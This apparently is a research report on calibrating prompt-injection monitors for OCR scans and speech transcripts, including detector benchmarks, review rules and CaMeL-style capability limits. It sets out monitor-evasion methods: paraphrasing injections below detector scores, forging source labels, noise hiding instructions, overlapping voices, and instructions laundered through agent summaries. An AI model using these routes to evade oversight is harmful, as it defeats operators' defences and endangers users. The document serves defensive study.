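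The test should also include attackers who adapt. Biswas had a language model write four paraphrases of each of 91 injections and kept the one that a detector scored lowest. Prompt-Guard-2's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%. But the paraphrases succeeded against a small target model only 15% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the originals. A tester therefore also has to run each altered attack on the acting model. For scans and calls, each new version also has to go through the recogniser, because an attacker can change the font or voice as well as the wording.

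Finally, a test should include inputs with a false source label or none. Suppose the operator uses the thresholds for accidental noise, 2.33 for typed text and 3.63 for transcripts, and an attacker gets a typed message labelled as a transcript. The monitor then catches 26% of such attacks instead of 75%. It catches an even smaller share of attacks in real transcripts, but OCR errors make some of those attacks fail. With the 59% discount from the test on Qwen, 54% of attacks sent as real scans would succeed, compared with 74% of clean attacks with a forged label. If the operator also applies the transcript threshold to unlabelled inputs, the attacker only has to remove the label. None of the studies described here tests forged or missing labels.

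### Why about 300 benign inputs?

If a monitor's true false-alarm rate on a channel were 1%, the chance of getting through n benign inputs without a false alarm would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% when

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

so the test needs 299 inputs. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, gets 298 from a Bayesian version of the same argument, applied to a promise of 99% accuracy.

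A good monitor can easily fail this test. If its actual false-alarm rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 inputs without a false alarm. A test that allows one false alarm needs 473 inputs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 inputs with no false alarms.

The number of benign inputs needed also grows with the number of channels. Three channels at four noise levels make 12 groups, and at 299 inputs each they need 3,588. To be 95% confident about all 12 at once, the tester would need about 546 per group, or 6,552 in total. *NormDetect* (2026), on detecting machine-written web text, reports its results in this way, with an upper bound on the false alarm rate for each section of the test data. In one set-up, the bound for text from Reddit was 1.05%, just over the 1% limit.

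Measuring detection rates also requires attacks. If a monitor catches 75 of 100 transcribed attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 82%. A sample of this size is enough to detect a fall to 14%, but not a small difference between two recognisers.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent and resemble future traffic. Three hundred recordings of one caller on one bad line are weak evidence about other callers. Messages that follow the same script aren't fully independent. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), on guardrails for AI agents, counts false alarms on 192 benign replies but calculates its margin of error by resampling 24 groups of replies that share a request template.

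### What calibration by channel can guarantee

The simplest method is to set a separate threshold for each channel, using benign inputs from that channel. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, has one threshold for text and another for images. Each threshold limits false alarms on its channel as long as future benign inputs resemble those used to set it.

The strength of that limit depends on the amount of data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that if a threshold flags at most a share q of m independent benign inputs, the true false-alarm rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

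$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 299 inputs, a q of 1% and 95% confidence, the limit is 8.9%, which is too loose to be very useful. Lowering it to 2% takes more than 18,000 inputs. The limit is loose because it has to hold for every possible threshold at once. The paper also notes that controlling false alarms doesn't limit misses.

Group-wise conformal prediction compares each new input with past benign inputs from the same channel. If n is the number of past inputs and k of them scored at least as high as the new one, the method calculates

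$$p = \frac{1 + k}{n + 1}$$

and flags the new input if p is 1% or less. With 99 past inputs, it flags only an input that scores higher than all of them. The false-alarm rate on each channel is then at most 1%, provided that new benign inputs are like the old ones.

That 1% is an average over all the samples of 99 inputs an operator might collect. For any particular sample, the chance that the true rate is above 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. If the operator collects 299 inputs and flags only scores above all of them, the chance falls to 5%, for the same reason that the test in the last section needed 299. But the average false-alarm rate also falls, to 0.33%, and at that rate the monitor in the running example catches 7% of transcribed attacks instead of 14%.

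Neither method covers a channel that the operator hasn't sampled. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) suggests calculating a threshold for each group and using the most cautious one everywhere, but says that even this has no formal guarantee for new groups. In the running example, this approach would also apply the transcript threshold of 3.29 to typed text, which would cut detection there from 75% to 39%.

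Multicalibration is a promise about probabilities instead of false alarms. As Brom defines it, the average gap between probability and outcome must be no larger than a small number κ in every group and every range of scores:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y - p \mid \text{group } G,\ \text{score in bin } b\,\right]\right| \leq \kappa$$

The groups can overlap, so an operator could require calibration for phone calls, for Spanish speakers and for Spanish speakers on the phone. In each group, an input scored 0.8 would then have about an 80% chance of being an attack. Calibration doesn't guarantee detection, because a monitor that gives every phone call the same score, the base rate of attacks among phone calls, is calibrated for phone calls. It also requires many labelled attacks, since each group needs enough of them in each range of scores.

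If attackers switch channels, a limit on false alarms still holds because it depends only on benign inputs, but calibrated probabilities can become wrong because they depend on the base rate of attacks in each channel. If all the attackers in the running example moved to transcripts, a transcript that had a 5.6% chance of being an attack would have a 37% chance, and the monitor would still report 5.6%.

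Some monitors produce scores that an operator can't calibrate by channel. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a monitor that reasons before it answers and gives 99.8% of inputs a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, so moving its threshold between those values changes hardly any decisions. Limiting false alarms to 1% cut its detection rate to about a tenth of what it had been.

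Calibration also failed when the data was divided very finely. Brom tried separate thresholds for 59 types of request, with about 17 calibration examples for each. With simple thresholds, accuracy fell below the guaranteed 99% in 34% to 85% of random splits of the data. A more careful rule met the guarantee, but only by never letting the model decide any request.

### Frozen thresholds on unfamiliar text

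Biswas set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of 399 benign prompts, then kept that threshold for every other test. Three of the detectors are small classifiers, and the fourth is a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, used to classify whether a text contains an injection. The table shows misses first and false alarms second.

| Test | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Qwen2.5-7B |
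|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts, where the threshold was set | 55% / 1% | 53% / 1% | 84% / 1% | 31% / 1% |
| Documents with a planted scam or misinformation | 65% / 40% | 22% / 15% | 90% / 3% | 47% / 0.1% |
| Documents with an instruction to change the output | 69% / 40% | 69% / 15% | 97% / 3% | 81% / 0.1% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 14% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 20% | 8% / 9% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | – / 46% | – / 19% | – / 13% | – / 3% |

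The three classifiers missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the test. They gave the missed attacks an average score of at most about 0.007, which indicates text that is almost certainly safe. These scores are low partly because a missed attack has to score below the threshold, and the thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028.

Qwen and ProtectAI-v2 had similar miss rates on instructions to change the output, but for different reasons. Qwen scored attacks higher than benign documents 91% of the time, but its scores were too low for the frozen threshold. Its false alarm rate was only 0.1%, so the threshold could be lowered. ProtectAI-v2 scored attacks higher than benign documents only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Resetting its threshold for 1% false alarms on those documents raised its miss rate from 69% to 99%. An operator whose monitor misses attacks in transcripts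 needs to know which fault it has, because a new threshold helps only with Qwen's.

ProtectAI-v2's scores also depended heavily on the text around an instruction. Biswas placed the same harmless-sounding instructions in 600 characters of either an ordinary document or meaningless padding. The average score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. Biswas didn't test whether transcription errors have a similar effect, but they might raise such a detector's scores even when the instruction is intact, because they make ordinary text less coherent.

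Injections that the two larger classifiers missed still succeeded 38% to 44% of the time against two small target models, about as often as those they caught (37% to 46%). The discount for garbled attacks assumed that an attack's score is unrelated to whether it works, which seems roughly true on clean text.

In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of detectors on 47,611 examples from four benchmarks. They fixed prompts and settings on separate data before the final test. One detector, Jev from the company TypeSafe, is trained to give calibrated probabilities for decisions. They tried temperature scaling on the other detectors, which divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number. This makes probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order.

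| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 0.897 | 8.4% | 0.221 | 0.269 |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 0.541 | not tried |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 1.2% | 0.821 | 0.571 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 0.9% | 0.801 | 0.607 |

Jev's flags have a likelihood ratio of 12.5 on this test, just above the 11.9 needed in the running example. The others have ratios below 11.9, and the smaller Prompt Guard was slightly more likely to flag a benign input than an attack.

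The ECE figures apply only to this unusual mixture, in which 88% of the examples were attacks. A program that scored everything 0 would have an ECE of 0.88 here and 0.005 at the running example's base rate. Temperature scaling improved the two Prompt Guards' ECE but couldn't help them catch more attacks at a given false-alarm rate, because it doesn't change how they rank inputs. Even after calibration, the scores weren't a good guide to which cases needed review. To miss only 1% of attacks, Lan and colleagues had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to a second model.

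A detector's published results can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work on a new channel. Meta reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, while Jacob and colleagues measured 13%. Their own detector, trained on a wider mix of data, caught 94.8%, although they tested it on their own benchmark.

A change in benign traffic alone can make a threshold miss its target false-alarm rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on 200 curated prompts, aiming for 5% false alarms. On prompts from real users, the false-alarm rate was above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts worked better, though not perfectly, when tested on another. An operator should therefore calibrate a phone monitor on real calls rather than on recordings of volunteers reading scripts.

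Resetting the threshold often fixes false alarms. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) moved detectors between two image-and-text datasets. With the old thresholds, the false alarm rate reached 79%, against a target of 5%. With thresholds reset on the new dataset's benign items, every configuration met the study's standard. The study used the same benign data to reset the thresholds and to evaluate them, so the result doesn't guarantee the false alarm rate on future inputs.

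### Typing errors and 51 other locales

Brom's study uses customers' requests, not attacks, but it comes closest to a full test of calibration under noise. Jev and a similar open-weight model, Laya, chose which of five descriptions matched a short request, such as one to delete a list. Brom used clean text to set a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of decisions would be right, and sent the rest to a person. Brom then added typing errors to a tenth of the words, swapped some neighbouring words, and removed punctuation, capitals and accents.

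To see how often the promise held, Brom repeated the calibration on 1,000 random samples.

| Model and language | Accuracy, clean → noisy | Calibrations that broke the promise, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% → 93.9% | 0% → 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% → 94.8% | 0% → 75% |
| Laya with extra training, Portuguese | 97.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 100% |
| Laya with extra training, English | 97.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 97% |

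A 1.3-percentage-point drop in accuracy was enough to break Jev's guarantee for English three times out of four. In a separate test, Brom searched for the most damaging typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests, and that single typo changed Laya's decision in 27.5% of cases. Confidence also gave little warning, since half of all the decisions that typos overturned had started with a confidence of at least 0.9999.

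Brom also calibrated Jev on English requests and tested it on the same requests in 51 other locales (a locale is a language as used in one country). The promised 95% accuracy held in only eight of them. Jev's ECE was between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale, so a tester who looked only at ECE would have expected no trouble. In English, the decisions that Jev made alone were 96.2% accurate, 1.2 points above the promised level, so the promise held only in locales where accuracy fell by less than 1.2 points.

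The same arithmetic applies to a monitor's false alarms. If the limit is 1% and a threshold gives exactly 1% on typed text, any rise in benign scores on transcripts will push the rate over the limit. A tester who knows how far the rate on clean text falls below the limit can estimate how much noise would push it over.

Calibrating separately in each locale helped, but it left the model deciding few requests by itself. With an English threshold, the original version of Laya met the guarantee only in Japanese. With a threshold for each locale and a strict statistical rule, it met the guarantee in 35 of the 51 locales, but in the median locale it decided only 45 of every 1,000 requests by itself. A separate threshold can reduce a weak model's mistakes largely because the model makes fewer decisions.

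Calibration also goes out of date. When Brom introduced new topics into a stream of requests, a fixed threshold left 94% of the later batches below the promised accuracy. Resetting the threshold after every batch of 500 cut that share to 37%, but people had to label about 30% of the requests.

### The closest tests to real transcripts

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the paired test needed for transcripts. They collected 38,675 web pages with prompt injections, most of them found on real websites, and made a copy of each page without the injection. Every page is available as HTML, simplified text, an outline of the kind screen readers use, and a screenshot. The table compares detectors on the HTML and screenshots of the test pages, half of which contained an injection. BrowseSafe-Guard, which the researchers trained on the benchmark, has one version for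 text and another for images.

| Detector | HTML, attacks caught / false alarms | Screenshots, attacks caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1% | 93% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% / 46% | 83% / 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 67% | 64% / 34% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95% / 48% | 25% / 7% |

The three general models flagged far fewer screenshots than HTML pages, whether or not the page contained an attack, even though nobody had changed a threshold. The drop was by far the largest for GPT-5.4 nano, so an operator can't apply the same correction to every model. BrowseSafe-Guard's flags have a likelihood ratio of about 73 on HTML and 15 on screenshots. Both are high enough to act on in the running example, but the margin on screenshots is slim.

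Format affected detection even among the text-only versions. On the simplified text, detection fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for some attacks, including those meant to override the user's preferences, but by only 4 points for attacks that tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The wording of the injection was the same in every version, so transcription errors can't explain the drops.

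Chen and colleagues checked that each injection survived in all four versions. If it didn't, they moved it elsewhere on the page, and after three failed attempts they dropped the page. This makes the comparison of formats fair, but it excludes from the test the main danger with OCR, which is that an instruction vanishes or changes on the way to the monitor.

*SnapGuard* (2026) tests detectors on screenshots with eight kinds of attack, and some of the detectors read text that a model such as DeepSeek-OCR has extracted from the image. But the results compare different detectors at a 5% false alarm rate, not the same detector on exact and extracted text, so they don't show how many misses the OCR errors caused.

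The substitutes for real transcription errors are weaker for speech. PL-Guard and Brom used random typos, so a threshold that works in their tests could still fail when a speech recogniser drops a clause or invents a sentence.

A first version of the missing experiment would be fairly small. For one channel at one noise level, a tester needs about 300 benign messages and 100 attacks. At 15 seconds each, that is 100 minutes of speech, preferably from many speakers. The tester could play the same recordings over a good phone line and then a bad one.

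## What can a monitor do besides moving the threshold?

When the noise is accidental, the best threshold in the running example catches only 9% of transcribed attacks. To do better, an operator can give the monitor more information about what the caller said or the page showed, send doubtful inputs to a person, or limit what an agent can do in response to a transcript.

### Scoring several possible transcripts

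A speech recogniser usually considers several versions of a sentence and outputs only the most probable one. A monitor can instead score each candidate and average the results, weighting each by the probability that the recogniser gives it:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{recording}) = \sum_t P(t \mid \text{recording}) \times P(\text{attack} \mid t)$$

Here t is a candidate transcript. The formula assumes that the recording contains no evidence of an attack beyond the words. Suppose a caller wants a bank's voice agent to reveal a security code:

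| Candidate | Probability of this transcript | Probability of attack, given these words | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Read me the coat" | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| "Read me the code" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| "Read me the quote" | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The total is 28.7%, far above the 5.6% at which flagging becomes worthwhile in the running example. A monitor that read only the top candidate would put the probability at 2% and allow the call.

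The exact weights matter little here. If the recogniser gave "code" only 4% and "coat" the rest of its share, the average would still be just above 5.6%. But averaging mostly adds flags when the threshold is low, because a candidate with an attack probability of 0.9 triggers a flag at a weight of only about 6%, even if the other candidates look completely innocent. Honest callers whose words sound like an attack would therefore cause more false alarms.

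A monitor can get the candidates by transcribing the recording several times with different amounts of randomness. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) describes a voice search system that transcribes each question five times this way and pools the documents it finds. A monitor that did the same would need about five times as much transcription and up to five times as many checks.

The evidence that extra candidate transcripts help comes from software that sorts ordinary requests. In *Improving Spoken Language Understanding By Exploiting ASR N-best Hypotheses* (2020), combining several candidates improved classification by a relative 14% to 25%, and by more where the top candidate was wrong. *HyPoradise* (2023) found that software identified what a speaker wanted slightly more often from the second candidate than from the top one (95.5% against 94.9%). When a language model used the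 whole list to write a corrected transcript, accuracy rose to 97.4%, close to the 97.9% for the exact text. Correction is riskier for an attack monitor, because a model that favors plausible wording may replace a rare attack phrase with a common innocent one.

The weights can also be wrong. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) reports that a recogniser's raw confidence in whole words on clean readings was off by less than 2 percentage points on average, but by 18 points in the worst range of scores. The paper's method cut the worst error for word fragments from 20 points to 4.5, but on recordings unlike its training data, the worst error was still almost 20 points.

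Averaging is most useful in a split design, where a voice agent may hear "code" even if the recogniser's top candidate is "coat". In a shared-transcript design, the agent also reads "coat", so a flag would reveal an attempted attack but prevent little damage. Averaging doesn't help in either design if the crucial words are missing from every candidate.

### Listening to the recording itself

A monitor can also take the recording as its input instead of a transcript. By Blackwell's result, the best possible monitor does at least as well with the recording as with a transcript. But real models often fail to use the extra information. In *Seamless* (2023), a toxicity classifier did about as well with speech as with transcripts, averaged over 21 languages.

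*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) compared the two approaches on spoken conversations. The researchers started with 100 safe conversations and had GPT-4o replace one turn at a time with something unsafe, such as a threat or a deception, at five levels of severity. This produced 24,000 unsafe versions, with the new turns read by a computer voice. Each judge gave every conversation a safety score between 0 and 1. Sensitivity was how far a judge's average score for unsafe versions fell below its score for safe conversations, at the severity level where the drop was smallest.

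| Judge | Input | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Exact transcript | 0.457 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Whisper Large transcript | 0.282 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Recording and exact transcript | 0.280 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Recording only | 0.154 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Recording and exact transcript | 0.231 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Exact transcript | 0.229 |
| MERaLiON | Recording only | 0.229 |

Whisper got only 1.95% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong, but switching to its transcripts cut Llama's sensitivity by more than a third. Ivry and Watanabe think a few errors on crucial words caused the drop. Even so, Llama with Whisper's transcripts did as well as the best of the three audio models. Adding the recording to an exact transcript hardly changed the sensitivity of Qwen2-Audio or Audio Flamingo.

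The recordings did help the judges rank how serious the unsafe turns were. For hate speech, judges with both the recording and the transcript put about 71% of pairs of severity levels in the right order, compared with 54% for judges with only the transcript. In a separate comparison, Ivry and Watanabe found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a sensitivity of 0.08 with either the transcript or the recording. With a Whisper transcript, its sensitivity fell to 0.015, whether or not it also had the recording. All of these models are fairly old, so a current model may use the sound better.

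*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines both kinds of input. One part of the monitor, SoundGuard, detects sounds such as gunfire and particular voices, such as a child's or a celebrity's. Another part transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the text. Written rules then combine the results. For example, the monitor blocks a recording that contains both a celebrity's voice and misinformation. The table shows results on the speech recordings in the paper's own benchmark.

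| Monitor | Words judged correctly | Words and voice both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-Audio | 84.6% | 28.9% |

When judging only the words, AudioGuard did as well from transcripts as Gemini did from the recordings. One reason is that Kang, Fang and Li trained its text classifier on sentences they had turned into speech and transcribed back, which raised the classifier's accuracy from 90.2%. AudioGuard's large lead on voices is less surprising, since SoundGuard was trained with labels for more than 6,000 named people, whom the general models had to identify without that training.

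AudioGuard also did best on average across other collections, but those results are harder to trust. On one of them, its reported accuracy was 91.3% on words and sound together but 86.2% on words alone, which shouldn't be possible if both figures cover the same recordings. AudioGuard's accuracy on words and voice together fell from 83.2% to 79.3% when the researchers mixed background noise into their speech recordings.

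Noise can still hide attacks from a monitor that uses no transcript. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small classifier to Whisper's audio encoder. It runs in about a tenth of a second on a mid-range graphics card, without waiting for the transcript. On 947 test recordings, it caught 293 of 300 attacks and wrongly flagged one of 647 harmless requests. Four of the seven attacks it missed had heavy background noise, such as restaurant sounds. The one false alarm came from a speaker with a non-native accent talking over someone else.

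Those results would be more than good enough for the running example, but voice actors recorded the attacks in studios, and the researchers didn't test phone-quality sound. They also didn't run a transcript-based monitor on the same recordings, so the accuracy may be high only because the scripted attacks were easy to recognise.

A monitor that listens to the audio should help most where the harm depends on something other than the words. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested models on requests that are harmless in writing but call for caution because of who is speaking or what is happening nearby. When a child's voice made the request, Gemini 3 Pro took the risk into account 39.5% of the time and GPT-4o-Audio never did. The safest of three text models did so 92.5% of the time when a written note said the speaker was a child. Further tests on the same recordings showed that the audio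 models often recognised such cues but still failed to act on them, as in Mangla's study of voice agents.

Wang and colleagues also had a second speaker talk over the first with an adversarial instruction. This turned 47% to 78% of a model's safe refusals into unsafe answers. They tested assistants, not monitors, but a monitor built on such a model might also follow a voice in the recording it is supposed to check. A fixed classifier like the one in VoiceSHIELD has no instructions to override, though attackers can still look for sounds it misclassifies.

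For most phone lines, it is probably better to keep a good transcript-based monitor and add a separate detector for a few important sounds, such as a second voice coaching the caller. Replacing OCR text with page images is less promising at present, because general models caught fewer attacks in screenshots than in HTML.

### Sending doubtful inputs to a person

So far, the cost rule has offered a choice between flagging an input and allowing it. Suppose the operator can instead block it, allow it or have a person review it. Let p be the probability that the input is an attack. As before, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 16.7, and a review costs 0.3 and always gives the right answer. The expected costs are then

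$$\text{allow: } 16.7\,p \qquad \text{review: } 0.3 \qquad \text{block: } 1-p$$

Review has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above 0.3 / 16.7, or 1.8%, and a lower expected loss than blocking when 1 − p is above 0.3, or p is below 70%. The operator should therefore allow inputs below 1.8%, review those between 1.8% and 70%, and block the rest. Statisticians call this Chow's rule. If the loss from a review were above 0.94, review would never be the best choice, because allowing or blocking would always have a lower expected loss.

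The next table applies the rule to 100,000 typed messages and to 100,000 transcripts, each with 500 attacks.

| | Typed text | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks allowed | 71 | 329 |
| Attacks reviewed | 283 | 171 |
| Attacks blocked | 146 | 0 |
| Benign inputs reviewed | 2,640 | 4,840 |
| Benign inputs blocked | 19 | 0 |
| Total cost | 2,090 | 7,000 |
| Total cost without review | 3,080 | 8,070 |

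Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer cuts the cost by 32% for typed text but by only 13% for transcripts. Noise pulls the monitor's probabilities towards the base rate of 0.5%, which is below the range that triggers review. When an attack with an average score is typed, the monitor gives it a 31% probability of being an attack and sends it to a reviewer. When it is transcribed, the probability is only 1.1%, so the monitor allows it. Two thirds of transcribed attacks fall below the review range, so reviewers never see them. These low probabilities are justified, given how rare attacks are.

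That changes if attacks become more common or more harmful. If all the attackers in the earlier example switched to transcripts, the monitor would assign the same average transcribed attack a 9.9% probability of being an attack and send it to review. If a miss cost 500 instead, the review band would start at 0.06%, below the base rate. Reviewers would then see 99% of transcribed attacks, but also 86% of benign transcripts.

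Reviewers need the recording or the scan, because a person who reads only the transcript has no more evidence than the monitor. Even with the original, reviewers make mistakes. In a small study by Ivry and Watanabe, raters with both the recording and the text recognised 97.2% of the unsafe conversations but also marked 15.3% of the safe ones as unsafe. At these error rates, the expected loss from a review is about 0.45 for a benign input and 0.77 for an attack, and the review band shrinks to between 2.8% and 42%. The raters may have been unusually suspicious, since most of the conversations in their sample were unsafe.

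### Asking before acting

The monitor can also ask the sender to clarify a doubtful input. Asking a caller to repeat an unclear account name takes less work than a review and gives the monitor a second recording. This works well for accidental noise, but a fraudster can confirm the false instruction, so the company has to verify a changed bank account by calling a phone number it already had.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, tested a rule of this kind on language models that control robots. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse. The operator sets a cost for each combination:

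| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY estimates the probability of each condition and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. If an instruction could only be clear or unsafe, the robot would execute it when the probability of "clear" was above 94.7%, refuse when it was below 40%, and ask in between. An operator can change the costs without retraining anything.

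CATWAY gets the probabilities by having a model classify the instruction ten times and then rate how ambiguous, impossible and risky it is. A formula fitted on 432 household instructions combines these answers. Derner then tested the method unchanged on other household instructions, two new kinds of robot and a smart-home benchmark by other researchers, using three small models with and without reasoning. The table gives the average cost per instruction.

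| Method | Household | New robots | Smart home |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Simpler rule based on the ten votes | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt that asks for a decision | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

Telling the model how bad each outcome would be helped, but calculating the decision outside the model, as CATWAY does, usually worked better. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model, while the prompt with that information led to four executions in 852 decisions, a difference that could be chance. But CATWAY needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one, and it executed 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. The simpler rule did about as well outside the household setting.

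The ten votes were often unanimous, which was a problem when Derner used them alone with the same cost rule. For one model, ten votes for "clear" translated into a probability of about 86%, too low for the robot to act. As a result, the robot never executed a clear instruction in two of the six model set-ups. A monitor that outputs only a verdict has the same weakness, because asking it ten times may produce ten identical answers, which don't show whether an input belongs in the review band.

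Derner used written instructions without transcription errors. An operator would have to refit the probabilities on real transcripts, since a formula fitted on clean text could assign high confidence to a wrong judgment about a misheard command.

### Limiting what a transcript can trigger

All of these methods still depend on the monitor noticing something. An operator can instead restrict what text from a channel can do, whatever score the monitor gives it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It separates planning a task from reading untrusted text (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

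Suppose an employee asks the bookkeeping agent to pay an invoice from a known supplier. A language model that sees only this request writes a short program to read the scan, extract the supplier's name and the amount, look up the supplier's account in the company's records and make the payment. A second language model, which can't use any tools, does the extraction from the OCR text. The system tags each extracted value with its source and who may see it. Before every tool call, ordinary code checks the tags against the operator's rules. One rule might allow payments only to account numbers from the company's own records.

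If the scan contains an instruction to pay a different account, the model that writes the program never receives it. The instruction can at most change the values that the reading model extracts. This protection doesn't depend on detecting the instruction, so OCR errors that hide it don't weaken the protection. The rule also treats sharp and blurry scans alike, so attackers gain nothing by adding noise, and honest suppliers with bad cameras aren't at a disadvantage.

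Three recent tests measured how well CaMeL protects agents and how many tasks they can still complete.

| Test | Successful attacks, without → with CaMeL | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer, on a separate benchmark |
| Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, 15 open-weight models | 16.7% → 0.14% | 59.4% → 24.9% |
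| *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly written cases | 17.5% → 2.5% | 27.5% with CaMeL |

In all three, the protection is strong, but the loss of usefulness is large. Stronger models lose less usefulness. For the two best models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the share of completed tasks fell by 13.4 percentage points. But those models resisted nearly all the attacks without CaMeL, so it could improve their security only slightly on this benchmark. Attackers who adapt to a particular model would probably succeed more often.

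Small models often fail with CaMeL because they can't write the program it requires. In tests by Xu and colleagues, up to 68% of a model's attempts produced no program that ran. Each task also took about 94,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) with CaMeL and 28,000 without it.

*The Devil is in the Context* reports results for PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. PromptArmor allowed 7.5% of attacks to succeed but completed 90% of the tasks. Every percentage reported there is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests the test had only about 40 cases. PromptArmor and CaMeL may therefore differ by two successful attacks.

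### When the limits cost more than the attacks

Whether a loss of usefulness like this is worthwhile depends mostly on how much damage a missed attack does. Suppose a task that fails because of CaMeL is as bad as a false alarm, and that 21.6% of benign inputs in the running example fail this way. The total harm would equal about 21,500 false alarms, compared with 8,350 with no defence. But if each miss were as bad as 500 false alarms, the total would be 250,000 with no defence, about 76,000 with the best threshold for transcripts, and about 25,000 with CaMeL.

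An operator can avoid most of the cost by restricting only the actions that could do serious damage. If 2% of 99,500 honest invoices ask for payment to a new account, and having a person confirm each of those requests costs 0.3, the total cost is about 600.

CapLite, Xu and colleagues' alternative, applies a similar rule to every action that changes something. The recipient, the amount and anything else that decides whom or what the action affects must appear in the user's own request, or the agent asks for confirmation. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and the system used fewer tokens than an agent with no defence. But it completed only 28.1% of tasks without an attack, mainly because small models planned badly. The rule also fits some jobs poorly. An employee who says "pay this invoice" usually expects the agent to find the amount on the invoice, so CapLite would have to ask for confirmation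 every time.

The limits work only if the system keeps track of where each piece of text came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database and another sent messages. A coordinating agent summarised the database's contents and included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent. An instruction hidden in the database therefore became part of a trusted request, and the messaging agent sent private data to an outsider. The same could happen if an agent summarised a scanned letter and passed on the summary, which would contain no OCR errors but would still be based on a stranger's text.

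Their solution passes such text between agents as data and keeps it out of the instructions. It stopped all the attacks in their benchmark, but it reduced the share of completed tasks on the separate benchmark by a further 3.2 points on average.

A partial version of CaMeL may not help. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate that checked an agent's commands against a policy based on the user's request, without separating the planning model from the untrusted text. The gate produced no measurable drop in successful attacks. An operator who restricts payments still has to check whether an attacker could do the same damage by changing a supplier's record and waiting for the next payment.

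### False information that contains no instruction

CaMeL stops a scan from adding steps to the agent's plan, but it doesn't check whether the information in the scan is true. Without any hidden instruction, a fraudster can send an invoice for work that nobody did, or an OCR error can change USD 426,370 to USD 420,370. In both cases the agent follows the right plan but uses false information. The remedy is to compare the invoice with something the sender doesn't control, such as the purchase order.

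False information can also affect which of the plan's existing steps run. If the program pays urgent invoices at once and holds the others for a day, anyone can skip the wait by writing "urgent" on the page. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their system doesn't prevent it. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs, so an operator can require a person's approval before a payment on every possible path. Writing "urgent" could then still change when an invoice is paid, but a person would have to approve the payment first.

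Another gap is that Xu and colleagues restrict whom the agent can write to, but not what it says in a message or in its final answer to the user. A scanned brochure could still lead the agent to recommend a bad hotel. When the danger is a threat or abuse aimed at the person on the phone, there is no tool call to block, so the operator still has to rely on detecting it.
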